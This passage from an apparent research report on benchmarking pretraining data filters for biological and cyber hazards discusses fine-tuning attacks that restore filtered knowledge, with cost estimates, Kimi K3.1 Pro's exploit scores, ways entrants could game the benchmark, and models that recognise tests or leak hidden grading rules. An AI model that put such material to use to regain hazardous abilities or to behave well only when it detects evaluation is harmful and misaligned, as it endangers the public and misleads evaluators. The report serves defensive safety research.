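Fine-tuning can also improve the unfiltered reference model, so the measured recovery depends on whether the filtered model is compared with the reference before or after fine-tuning. In a further experiment, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of non-viral mutations only. The filtered model's score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, and the filtered model still scored 0.091 below it, so the gap between the two fine-tuned models was only about a fifth smaller than the original gap.

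The reference model before any fine-tuning is the better target for measuring recovery cost. It stays the same for every attack, and it represents what the attacker could have had if the developer had not filtered the data.

A recovered model can match the unfiltered one on one test without being equivalent to it, so Maiwald and colleagues gave both the same further training on viral and non-viral mutations. The two models ended within 0.001 of each other on new viral tests, while the filtered model that had not been through recovery ended 0.063 lower, so the recovery improved more than one measure.

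#### Damage to other abilities

At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning had raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats by the time viral performance had recovered. This was a larger change than the filter had caused, but far smaller than the 0.36 to 0.44 nats by which fine-tuning improved viral performance. A benchmark should report this increase alongside the compute and dollar cost of recovery, in addition to applying the utility limit from the previous section. One result from the table would then read "4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, or $14 to $15, with a rise of 0.011 to 0.026 nats on other proteins".

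### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover the removed capability. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite for medical text.

The teams may have reached different results because they set their pretraining token budgets differently. Suppose the tokens needed for recovery grow with parameter count N as N^γ. Maiwald and colleagues used the same pretraining budget at every model size, so recovery tokens as a share of that budget also grow as N^γ. Rathi and Radford increased the budget in proportion to N, so their share scales as N^(γ−1). For any γ between 0 and 1, the share rises with model size in the first study and falls in the second.

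The protein results fit this explanation. Between 150 and 650 million parameters, the number of tokens needed roughly tripled while the model became about four times larger, which makes γ about 0.75. The trend is less clear above that size because the token intervals for the 650-million and 3-billion-parameter models overlap. Their intervals in operations do not overlap, because each token takes about four times as much computation in the larger model. On the mutation test, however, the larger model needed more tokens.

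The choice of learning rate is another possible explanation. Rathi and Radford used the rate that restored each model fastest, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used the same rate for all model sizes. If that rate suited small models better, it would have made large ones look harder to restore.

The amount of training needed to restore a capability also depends on how the data was filtered. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, recovery after replacing medical tokens with placeholders took 13 times as many training tokens as recovery after RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Recovery after deleting whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi found that the computation needed to undo their pretraining method grew more than fivefold from their smallest model to their largest.

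A benchmark should therefore rank entries at one scale by tokens or operations, and avoid using shares of the training budget to compare scales. DataComp-LM's 1B-1x and 1B-5x scales could test the explanation directly, because they use the same model size but different training budgets. If undoing a filter took the same number of tokens at both scales, the share at 1B-5x would be a fifth of that at 1B-1x, even though the attacker would need the same amount of compute.

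Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. For a model with 300 billion parameters, 100 times the size of their largest, the cost would be about $8,000 if the number of tokens stayed the same and about $250,000 if it grew with γ = 0.75. A well-funded group could afford even the higher figure, though both are extrapolated far beyond the data.

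### The attacker's data

All these costs depend on what data the attacker can train on. Maiwald and colleagues used the removed sequences themselves and did not count the cost of finding or preparing them. Omitting that cost is reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant data is public, but they warn that it may not be for other kinds of data.

An attacker may not need all the removed data to restore a capability. When Maiwald and colleagues left out the virus family that contributed most to the effect, performance on the others recovered with similar effort. But the data used instead has to be closely related to the test viruses. Wei and colleagues' quick result depended on near relatives. Two experiments used more distant ones. In one, 1,000 training steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, but it stayed above the level for harmless sequences. In the other, 2,000 steps had no significant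 effect.

Attacking each entry with the documents its own filter removed would reward imprecise filters. Suppose one entrant removes 1% of the pool, nearly all of it hazardous, while another removes the same documents along with eight times as much harmless text. An attacker using the second entrant's discards would have to train on about nine times as many tokens to cover the same hazardous material, so the second filter would look much harder to undo even though it removed no additional dangerous knowledge.

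The organisers should therefore build one attack collection from the shared safety labels and use it on every entry. They can run the attacks themselves, so this does not require them to publish the collection. Each entry should face three versions of the attack:

- **Full data:** the whole collection, which gives the cost for an attacker who already has everything.
- **Partial data:** a random tenth of the collection, repeated as often as the attacker likes.
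- **Related data:** public text from neighbouring subjects, with the forget domain itself left out.

The full-data cost should determine the ranking, because it does not depend on dangerous text being hard to find. The other two costs would show how much of an entry's resistance does depend on that. If the removed capability can be restored for $50 with the full collection but not for $5,000 with related text, controlling access to the data may protect the model better than a stricter filter.

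## Kimi K3.1 Pro: a developer's filtering claim without a public test

Researchers trained most of the filtered models discussed so far to study filtering, and nearly all of these models are small. In October 2026, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, reported how a filter had affected Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models. Developers rarely publish such a comparison. But Moonshot used its own unpublished test, so nobody outside the company can repeat it.

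### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were available to download. It says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time.

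*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the announcement's section on hacking in detail. As Moonshot increased post-training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept general coding tasks. It did not report removing anything from the pretraining data, so the released model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining.

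Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeds if it makes the program run code of an attacker's choosing within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports four scores. The last column shows how many tasks each score would represent if the test had 21.

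| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% | 19 |

All four scores are consistent, to the decimal place, with a test of 21 tasks. The only other test sizes below 200 that fit are multiples of 21, such as 42 and 63.

### How much the scores can show

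If the test had 21 tasks, the filter's measured effect is a difference of two tasks. The standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, treating the two results as independent, so a gap of 9.5 points could easily be due to chance. A gap of this size would reach two standard errors only with about 100 tasks. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

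Taken at face value, the unfiltered version gained 57 points over K3, and removing the security data reduced that gain by only a sixth. Either the filter missed a lot of relevant material, or most of the skill came from general practice at coding. The second explanation is plausible because writing an exploit requires many ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing one idea after another. The test also supplies the source code and a hint. Filtering similarly made little difference on the open-book test in Deep Ignorance, which supplied an abstract.

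Allowing three attempts may hide part of the effect. If every task were equally hard and a model solved each with probability p per attempt, its score would be

1 − (1 − p)³.

A score of 81.0% would then correspond to a p of 42%, and 90.5% to a p of 54%. These figures are only illustrative because real tasks vary in difficulty, but the first-attempt success rate would also be worth publishing.

The comparison with K3 shows even less about data. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese news site IT Home, reports that K3.1 Pro had far more reinforcement learning and that Moonshot replaced some of its attention layers with a more efficient kind. The comparison with the unfiltered version is better controlled, but it combines two interventions, filtering the midtraining data and removing reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot could have separated them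 by training two more versions, each with only one of these changes. In a fixed-recipe benchmark, entrants could filter the midtraining data but not remove reinforcement-learning tasks, because all entries would share the same reinforcement learning.

### What a shared benchmark would add

#### A test that someone else holds

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights were due for release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, a public test of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

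K3's 32% on ExploitBench and its 33.3% on Moonshot's test measure different things. ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash. K3 didn't manage to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 of them on average. Moonshot's test counts a task as a success only if the model runs its own code, and K3 did so on a third of the tasks. Moonshot's tasks therefore seem to be easier or to come with more help. An easy test is a poor choice for measuring a filter on a strong model, because the filtered and unfiltered versions will both score close to the maximum.

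The two institutes also tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so filtering the training data may be the only protection for a model like this.

No outside group appears to have published a similar test of K3.1 Pro since its weights came out. The model ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which is based on more than 17,500 real work sessions but does not cover hacking. AISI would be well placed to test K3.1 Pro. According to Import AI (2026), the institute compares open and closed models on 70 narrow tests of hacking skills, and planned to test K3 on them once its weights were public.

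Even a thorough outside test of K3.1 Pro would show only how capable the released model is. Measuring the filter's effect also requires the unfiltered version, which Moonshot can't publish without defeating the filter's purpose, though it could give a testing institute private access. A fixed-recipe benchmark avoids this problem by training its own reference model, but models of 7 billion parameters are too weak for tests like Moonshot's. The organisers would need simpler exercises, such as spotting the flaw in a short program. They should repeat these exercises after the shared reinforcement learning, since that is when Moonshot saw the skill grow.

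#### A fine-tuning test

Moonshot's published scores are for the model as released, but anyone can now train it further. To test the risk of such training in its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, OpenAI made the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025). The biology training used tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and the hacking training used competition exercises in which the player has to break into a system. The resulting model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

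Running the same procedure on K3.1 Pro would show what a capable attacker could get from it. The computation might be affordable, since training on 305 million tokens, the amount used in Deep Ignorance, would take about 190 exaFLOPs, or $630 at the chip speed and rental price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. The true cost would be higher, because even a compressed copy of the weights fills about 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 H100 chips. Moonshot also removed practice at security tasks, which an attacker might have to recreate through reinforcement learning, and that takes more computation than training on text.

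#### A capability cost

Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That shows the model is good at coding, but determining whether the filter lowered its score, and by how much, would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test.

Defensive security is the neighbouring subject most at risk. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models help organisations check their own software, including neglected old systems. Finding a flaw to repair it requires much of the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. If the filter reduced both abilities equally, it weakened one of the company's arguments for releasing the weights. A benchmark should therefore score finding and repairing flaws separately from both exploiting them and general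 programming.

### Developers disagree about whether filtering is worthwhile

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has explained why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering's main advantage is making jailbreaks and stolen weights matter less, since the model never had the knowledge. But Anthropic found that removing only text directly about such weapons had fairly small effects, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei expected that making a model truly unhelpful for building these weapons would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would become much less useful to scientists.

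He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research. A model that can search the web can look up what its developer left out, and one that reasons well enough may infer some of it. Anthropic also tried filtering such material but did not find the result reassuring enough. It prefers classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, because it can update them when someone discovers a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering for other purposes, such as keeping a model from reading research on how to control AI systems.

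O'Brien replied that he would like to see the evidence. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, and whether its tests were exam questions or realistic tasks. He also asked whether it had run all the experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones. He said that in his own work, replacing the removed text with general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

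His more important objection was that Wei's argument applies only to models that people use through the developer's own service. Anthropic can weigh filtering against classifiers because it runs Claude itself and sees every request. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier. O'Brien has since become less hopeful about filtering for open-weight models too, but that doesn't give their developers a way to monitor use.

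He thought the choice was less stark than Wei suggested, even for closed models. A company could pretrain a model on filtered data, offer it to most customers, and train a copy further on the removed text for registered biologists. OpenAI already restricts a dangerous ability by user, though not by filtering data. It planned to give only a limited group of testers the full hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

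Anthropic's own 2025 experiment, by Chen and colleagues, was more favourable to filtering than Wei's account. The two are compatible if they answer different questions. Chen and colleagues found that filtering reduced dangerous knowledge, cutting the model's above-chance score by a third, with no reported loss of useful abilities. Wei asked whether filtering reduces that knowledge enough to replace other safeguards, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment two-thirds of the above-chance score remained.

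Moonshot's result fits Wei's prediction that a narrow filter does little to a capable model with tools, though the result concerns hacking and Wei's argument was about weapons. The result also illustrates O'Brien's point, since Moonshot had no way to monitor the model after release. Moonshot's alternatives were to remove much more data, delay the release, or keep the weights private.

### Why a developer might enter or stay away

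A public comparison would make a developer with a good filter more credible, which would help Moonshot. The White House has accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and a US official alleged that it trained Kimi K3 on outputs from an Anthropic model. China has proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Regulators in either country have more reason to trust an outside score than one a company reports for itself.

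A developer could enter the benchmark without revealing its training data, because entrants apply their filters to a public pool. But it would have to submit its filter, which competitors could copy. A developer could also use the winning filter without entering, which would be good for safety but leave the benchmark short of entrants.

Publishing a score also exposes a developer to criticism. Moonshot now has to explain why it released a model that solves 81% of its exploit tasks, while a developer that never ran such a test faces no such question. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same comparison. If large customers or governments asked for it, the first developers to publish would be at less of a disadvantage.

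Companies that keep their weights private have less to gain because they can rely on monitoring. Anthropic might still benefit from submitting the filters it found disappointing to the benchmark. A poor result would support its decision and answer several of O'Brien's questions, at little commercial cost.

#### A good score as reassurance

K3.1 Pro's hacking score was more than double that of K3, which anyone could already download. Headlines said that Moonshot had cut the model's hacking skills, which is true in comparison with a version the public never had.

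Moonshot's rule for releases is also relative. The company says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard is undemanding. AISI found that two other leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, so they would probably have met it without any filter. AISI warns against taking comfort from the gap, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes its view that open models' growing abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

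Developers could misuse a benchmark result in the same way, and more easily, because the benchmark would rank a filter applied to a small model, not the product. A company could enter a strict filter, win, and then use a milder one on the model it sells. The organisers can't prevent this, but they can set conditions for citing a result. Any developer that mentions its rank when releasing a model should have to state whether it used the same filter on that model. It should also have to report absolute scores for that model and its previous open release on a test held by someone else.

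## How entrants could raise the score without making models safer

A high rank can mislead even if a developer uses the winning filter unchanged, because entrants compete on a score that only approximates safety. Under Goodhart's law, such an approximation gets worse once people target it. The law began as an economist's remark about monetary policy, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse.

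### Goodhart's law in a data competition

An entry's published score can be written as

M = G + X + ε,

where G is the real gain in safety, X is what the entrant gained by fitting the test, and ε is chance. If the three are independent and normally distributed, the share of an entry's lead over the average that is real is, on average,

Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + Var(ε)).

Suppose the real safety gain G has a standard deviation of 5 points across entries and the noise ε has a standard deviation of 2. If nobody fits the test, on average 86% of an entry's lead reflects a real difference in safety. If the gain from fitting the test, X, also has a standard deviation of 5 points, that share falls to 46%. The correlation between score and safety is then 0.68 across all entries but 0.36 among the top-scoring tenth, which are the entries developers would copy.

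The result can be worse if X, the error in the score, is occasionally very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. An entrant who exploited a large loophole could then outscore every entrant who had made models safer.

### Five ways to fit the test

An entrant can build a filter from the test's source material. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist terms from the same collection of papers as the WMDP-Bio questions. They also used it for the text in their main fine-tuning attack and the abstracts in their open-book test. A hazardous subject missing from those papers could have passed through the filter without affecting any of the scores. This limited the original study but was hardly a fault, since the team mainly wanted to know whether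 a model continues to lack knowledge of a subject that its developer has removed. In a competition, entrants could use the collection to target their filters at the tested subjects.

Entrants who add text can base it on the test questions. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents on good behaviour, roughly 2 million tokens, for each Articles question. They wrote none for the Textbook questions, where the model also improved greatly, so preparation for particular questions can't explain most of the effect. But Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so the Textbook questions test new scenarios but not a new kind of question. The study disclosed the overlap and included a control for it, whereas an entrant would have no reason to leave out any test questions when generating documents.

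Data can also teach models the answer format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models released before and after November 2023. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions, both gaps shrank to half a point. On two other tests, the newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

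Tice and colleagues added 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining to teach their models the format. All the main models received these questions, so the comparison was fair. In a competition, an entrant could add such questions on history and law to hide a loss of ability, and remove biology quizzes to make the model appear to know less biology than it does.

An entrant could also remove only the facts that the test covers. No study discussed here did this, but the tools exist. The data-tracing experiment on a Deep Ignorance model found a small part of the text that mattered far more than the rest. Suppose 1,000 public questions each depend on 200 pages. Deleting all 200,000 pages would remove less than 0.2% of the documents in a 7B-1x training set. The forget score would drop to chance with almost no loss of ability, so this entry would beat every filter that wasn't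 built around the test on both axes.

Finally, a model can learn to recognise the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model that acts on this recognition may behave differently in real use. It distinguishes awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the test environment. A high-stakes task may look like a test wherever it appears, so a model would be just as likely to take it for a test in real use, and the results would still be representative. Clues that occur only in the test environment are more of a problem because they are absent in real use.

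Pretraining text could supply such clues. Tice and colleagues note that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when it is being watched. An entrant could go further and add thousands of short dilemmas, each with two options and a virtuous answer. The model might then learn to behave well only when a prompt has that layout. The original study probably avoided this problem because its documents were articles, stories and lectures.

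A model can learn a test's hidden content, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. One task in the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. When researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included four vocal ranges that the hidden grading code checks but the task doesn't mention. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the model stated apparent hidden rules while solving 14.3% of tasks, compared with 1.6% for Kimi K3. The paper traces this to post-training, which entrants in a data competition would not control, but text containing grading rules could enter at any stage of training.

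### How much leaderboards overfit

Older evidence from Kaggle competitions is reassuring. Participants see their scores on a public part of the test while they work, and a private part decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two parts in 120 competitions. Even among the best submissions, overfitting typically amounted to less than 1 point of accuracy. The exceptions had unusual test sets, including one with only 90 public examples and another with data from seven people.

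In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set after the original had been heavily used for almost a decade. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, but their ranking barely changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting the old test, the newer models should have lost more than the older ones. The team concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder.

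These studies looked at people who reused a test, and reuse is an inefficient way to cheat in a data competition. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that tests whose questions have two possible answers are the most vulnerable to overfitting from reuse. In the worst case, someone who learns k scores on n such questions can inflate a score by on the order of √(k/n). For 15 scores on the 1,503 Textbook questions, that is about 10 points, ignoring a constant factor. But this attack requires control over each answer. An entrant who submits training data has much less control and needs a new pretraining run for each attempt.

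Training on test material does far more damage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models a few solved questions followed by an unsolved one, and let them keep writing after they answered it. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The paper recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every reproduced question as wrong.

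| Base model | Original average | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first to last. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway, but it also misses questions that the model memorised and did not write out.

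Developers can also gain from private attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

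Small leads may be noise even without such selection. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and in 391 of them the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant.

Other recent tests show less distortion. *GIM* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.97 between public and private scores across 47 model configurations. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use, most models scored higher on the public half, by up to 9.6 points. The paper treats this gap as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination, because it compared only a few models, divided unevenly among developers. Overfitting is not inevitable, but a safety benchmark in which entrants write the training text is closer to the ERNIE case than to Kaggle.

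### Remedies, their costs and what they miss

#### Sealed tests

The organisers should commission a second set of questions from experts who did not work on the public set, and never publish it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a suitable structure. It publishes one part for practice, ranks models on a hidden part, and keeps a third part in reserve in case the hidden one leaks.

A sealed safety test should differ in format from the public one, because hiding some questions from the same source is not enough. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) describes a Turkish speech-recognition model that ranked first on a leaderboard's overall average. It won every test set of the kind its training data covered but lost on a private set of noisy recordings. For knowledge, a sealed safety test could use cloze questions and short written answers. For dispositions, it could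 present the same dilemma as an email, a coding task and a conversation, which would also expose a model that behaves well only in two-option questions.

Comparing entries with the reference model makes differences between public and sealed test results easier to interpret. If an entry removes 90% of the reference model's above-chance knowledge on the public test but 40% on the sealed one, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, because each percentage is relative to the reference model's result on that test. All entries should also get the same practice questions before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend. Three passes over their 30 million tokens of multiple-choice practice would add less than 0.1% to the training tokens at the 7B-1x scale. The organisers would have to keep the forget domain out of the practice questions.

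Cost is the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A sealed test also can't catch mistakes that both groups of experts share, and outsiders have to trust its owners. The organisers could publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change. They should also fix the pass marks in advance. *AusClinBench* (2026), a medical test, raised its threshold for the leading model from 90% to 95% after its authors had seen results.

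#### Limits on submissions

Singh and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish every score, allow no withdrawals, and cap private variants at, say, three per developer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method called Thresholdout, which returns the result on the public data unless it differs from the hidden result by more than a noisy threshold, so entrants learn little about the hidden questions. Scoring each team on the sealed test once per round is simpler for a benchmark with few entries.

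Submission limits cost the organisers almost nothing, but they slow down honest teams that need feedback. They also can't stop an entrant from privately training many models and testing them on the public questions. At $4 per chip hour, 27 attempts at the 1B-1x scale would cost about $26,000. Retraining the leading entries with new seeds removes the advantage they gained from lucky runs, but not the advantage they gained by choosing data to suit the public questions.

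#### Inspection of the data

Inspectors should first look for test questions in the added text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A safety benchmark would need a much larger search, since the 3% limit on added text allows about 4 billion tokens at the 7B-1x scale. Software could search all of it, and people could read a sample. The organisers could also check the trained model for the same problem by letting it keep generating text after it answers, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did.

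*BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that paraphrased questions can get past string matching, and that datasets derived from a benchmark can leak it without repeating it word for word. Inspecting the data is even less useful when documents teach a general habit, such as choosing the virtuous option in short dilemmas, because no single document looks suspicious.

Deleted text needs a different check, in which the organisers use their shared safety labels to compare what an entrant removed with what the public test covers. If a filter dropped 95% of the hazardous documents relevant to public questions but only 10% of other hazardous documents, it almost certainly targeted the test. The comparison takes little computation once the labels exist, but it can't reveal hazardous documents that the labels missed.

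#### Surprise attacks

The attacks added each year after entries close would catch entrants who had prepared for the published list. The choice of attack matters. O'Brien and colleagues' combined defence withstood the open-book test but failed it when the model was fine-tuned first. Based on the earlier estimate for a shortened search, running each new fine-tuning attack on one model would take slightly under 2% of the computation used to pretrain a model at the 7B-1x scale.

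An entrant could remove only the facts that the public questions test. Trying a new attack does little to expose this if the organisers measure recovery with those same questions, because they don't cover the hazardous material the entrant left in the data. The organisers should therefore score every attack on the sealed questions.

#### A second hazard announced after entry

The most demanding check is to apply the entrant's method to a hazard that entrants did not know about in advance. Entrants would submit the program that builds their filter. After the deadline, the organisers would give the program a description and some example documents from a new subject, then train a model on the filtered text. Tuning to the original questions would not help. The organisers could reuse the same reference model, since it was trained on unfiltered text, as long as it scores high enough on the new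 subject for a drop to be measurable.

At $4 per chip hour, each additional model would cost about $960 at the 1B-1x scale and $14,800 at 7B-1x, so only finalists should take this test. Writing questions for another real hazard would be expensive, but a harmless substitute, such as a branch of medicine, could use existing exams and would need less security.

The drawback is that a good filter may depend on the details of one subject. A good biology filter that relies on distinctive vocabulary could fail on hacking material even if the entrant did not exploit the test. The benchmark should report the second score separately, as evidence of how widely a method works, and rank entries by the sealed test in the original domain.

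## What can be published: pools, labels, filters and models

Sealed questions and surprise hazards make cheating harder, but organisers have to keep them secret, and the organisers of a data competition normally publish everything. Anyone can repeat a DataComp-LM entry because the pool, the code and the selection methods are public. Doing the same for a competition about biological weapons would mean publishing a huge collection of web pages, with labels marking the dangerous ones. Entrants need such labels to build and test their filters, but an attacker could use them to find the dangerous pages and fine-tune a filtered model on exactly the pages its filter had removed.

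Maiwald and colleagues call their main result a possible information hazard (true information that could do harm if it spreads) because it shows how few resources someone needs to reverse a filter. They published it to show that open models need other safeguards. Whether to publish each part of a benchmark depends on how much it would add to what an attacker can already get, and how much research would suffer without it.

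### Text, labels and filters

Publishing the pool adds almost no risk, because DCLM-Pool is already public and came from web pages that anyone can collect. Without a public pool, entrants could not develop their filters on the text they will have to filter.

Labels are riskier to publish, as an experiment with Evo 2 shows. Black and colleagues had withheld the virus genomes they used to fine-tune the model. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent noticed that the dataset was unpublished and asked whether to contact its authors or rebuild it. Lukosiute told it to rebuild, so it downloaded genomes from a public database and fine-tuned the model. This took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent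 never refused. Median perplexity on held-out viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but the change was not statistically significant.

Withholding the genomes achieved little because the public database already records which virus each one belongs to. Web text has no such catalogue, and accurate hazard labels would create one. An attacker could make a crude version without these labels, since O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist with a model that anyone can download. Accurate labels would save the attacker from reading pages flagged by mistake, and severity scores would let the attacker find the most hazardous pages first.

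If the organisers withhold the labels, outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. The organisers could publish labels for a random sample of harmless biology pages, which would at least show entrants what to keep, but publishing labels for every harmless page would reveal the dangerous ones by elimination.

Publishing an accurate classifier would reveal nearly as much as publishing the labels, because anyone who had it could label the whole 7B-1x training set for roughly $430 in chip time. But the winning classifier is what other developers would most want to use. The organisers could give it to developers who ask and agree not to pass it on.

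Publishing an entry's final training set would also reveal what the entrant removed, because anyone could compare it with the pool. If 1% of the pool were hazardous and the organisers hid those deletions among random ones covering another 9%, only one missing page in ten would be hazardous, but a keyword search would still find many of them. The removed pages and the list of kept pages therefore have to stay private. Outsiders would lose the chance to spot mistakes like the basketball article that O'Brien and colleagues' filter discarded. The organisers could partly make up for this by publishing counts of removed pages by subject and examples of the harmless ones.

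### Models and attack results

O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, including the unfiltered reference model. That model contained less knowledge about hazardous biology than Llama 3.1 8B, which was already public, so releasing it gave attackers little they didn't already have. Its release lets outsiders measure the filter's effect, which nobody can do for Evo 2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. A benchmark should release its reference model as long as that model scores below existing open models on the sealed hazard questions. The filtered models contain even less hazardous knowledge, and outsiders need them to try new attacks.

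Maiwald and colleagues were more cautious and withheld all their model weights, the filtered and removed data, and the fine-tuning code. They published their settings and explained how to rebuild the datasets from public sequences, so others can repeat the study, but only by pretraining the models again. Wei and colleagues, who ran similar attacks on Evo 2, built their tests from public virus data and made their code public. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute helped write both Maiwald and colleagues' paper and Deep Ignorance, which released its models, so official policy does not explain the difference between the two.

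The organisers have to publish how much training each attack took, since that is one of the benchmark's scores. They don't need to release models that have regained the hazardous knowledge. Withholding attack code slows attackers somewhat, but less than it once did. Lukosiute's agent started from code that another team had published for viruses that infect bacteria, and adapted it to viruses that infect people.

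Two precedents show how to report a weakness without making it easier to exploit. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 52 models refuse dangerous biology questions. Most answered every question on one theme, and the paper reports this gap without identifying the theme. Righetti and colleagues sent their draft to AI companies, the American and British AI institutes and the EU's AI Office, and offered to delay publication by up to 90 days. A benchmark's maintainers could do the same when a new attack also works on widely used models.

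### Test questions

Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, screened their questions in three steps.

1. Subject experts flagged any question they thought contained sensitive information, and the team dropped it.
2. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for the same problem.
3. The team reviewed the dataset with outside lawyers for compliance with US export controls, which can restrict the publication of weapons-related information.

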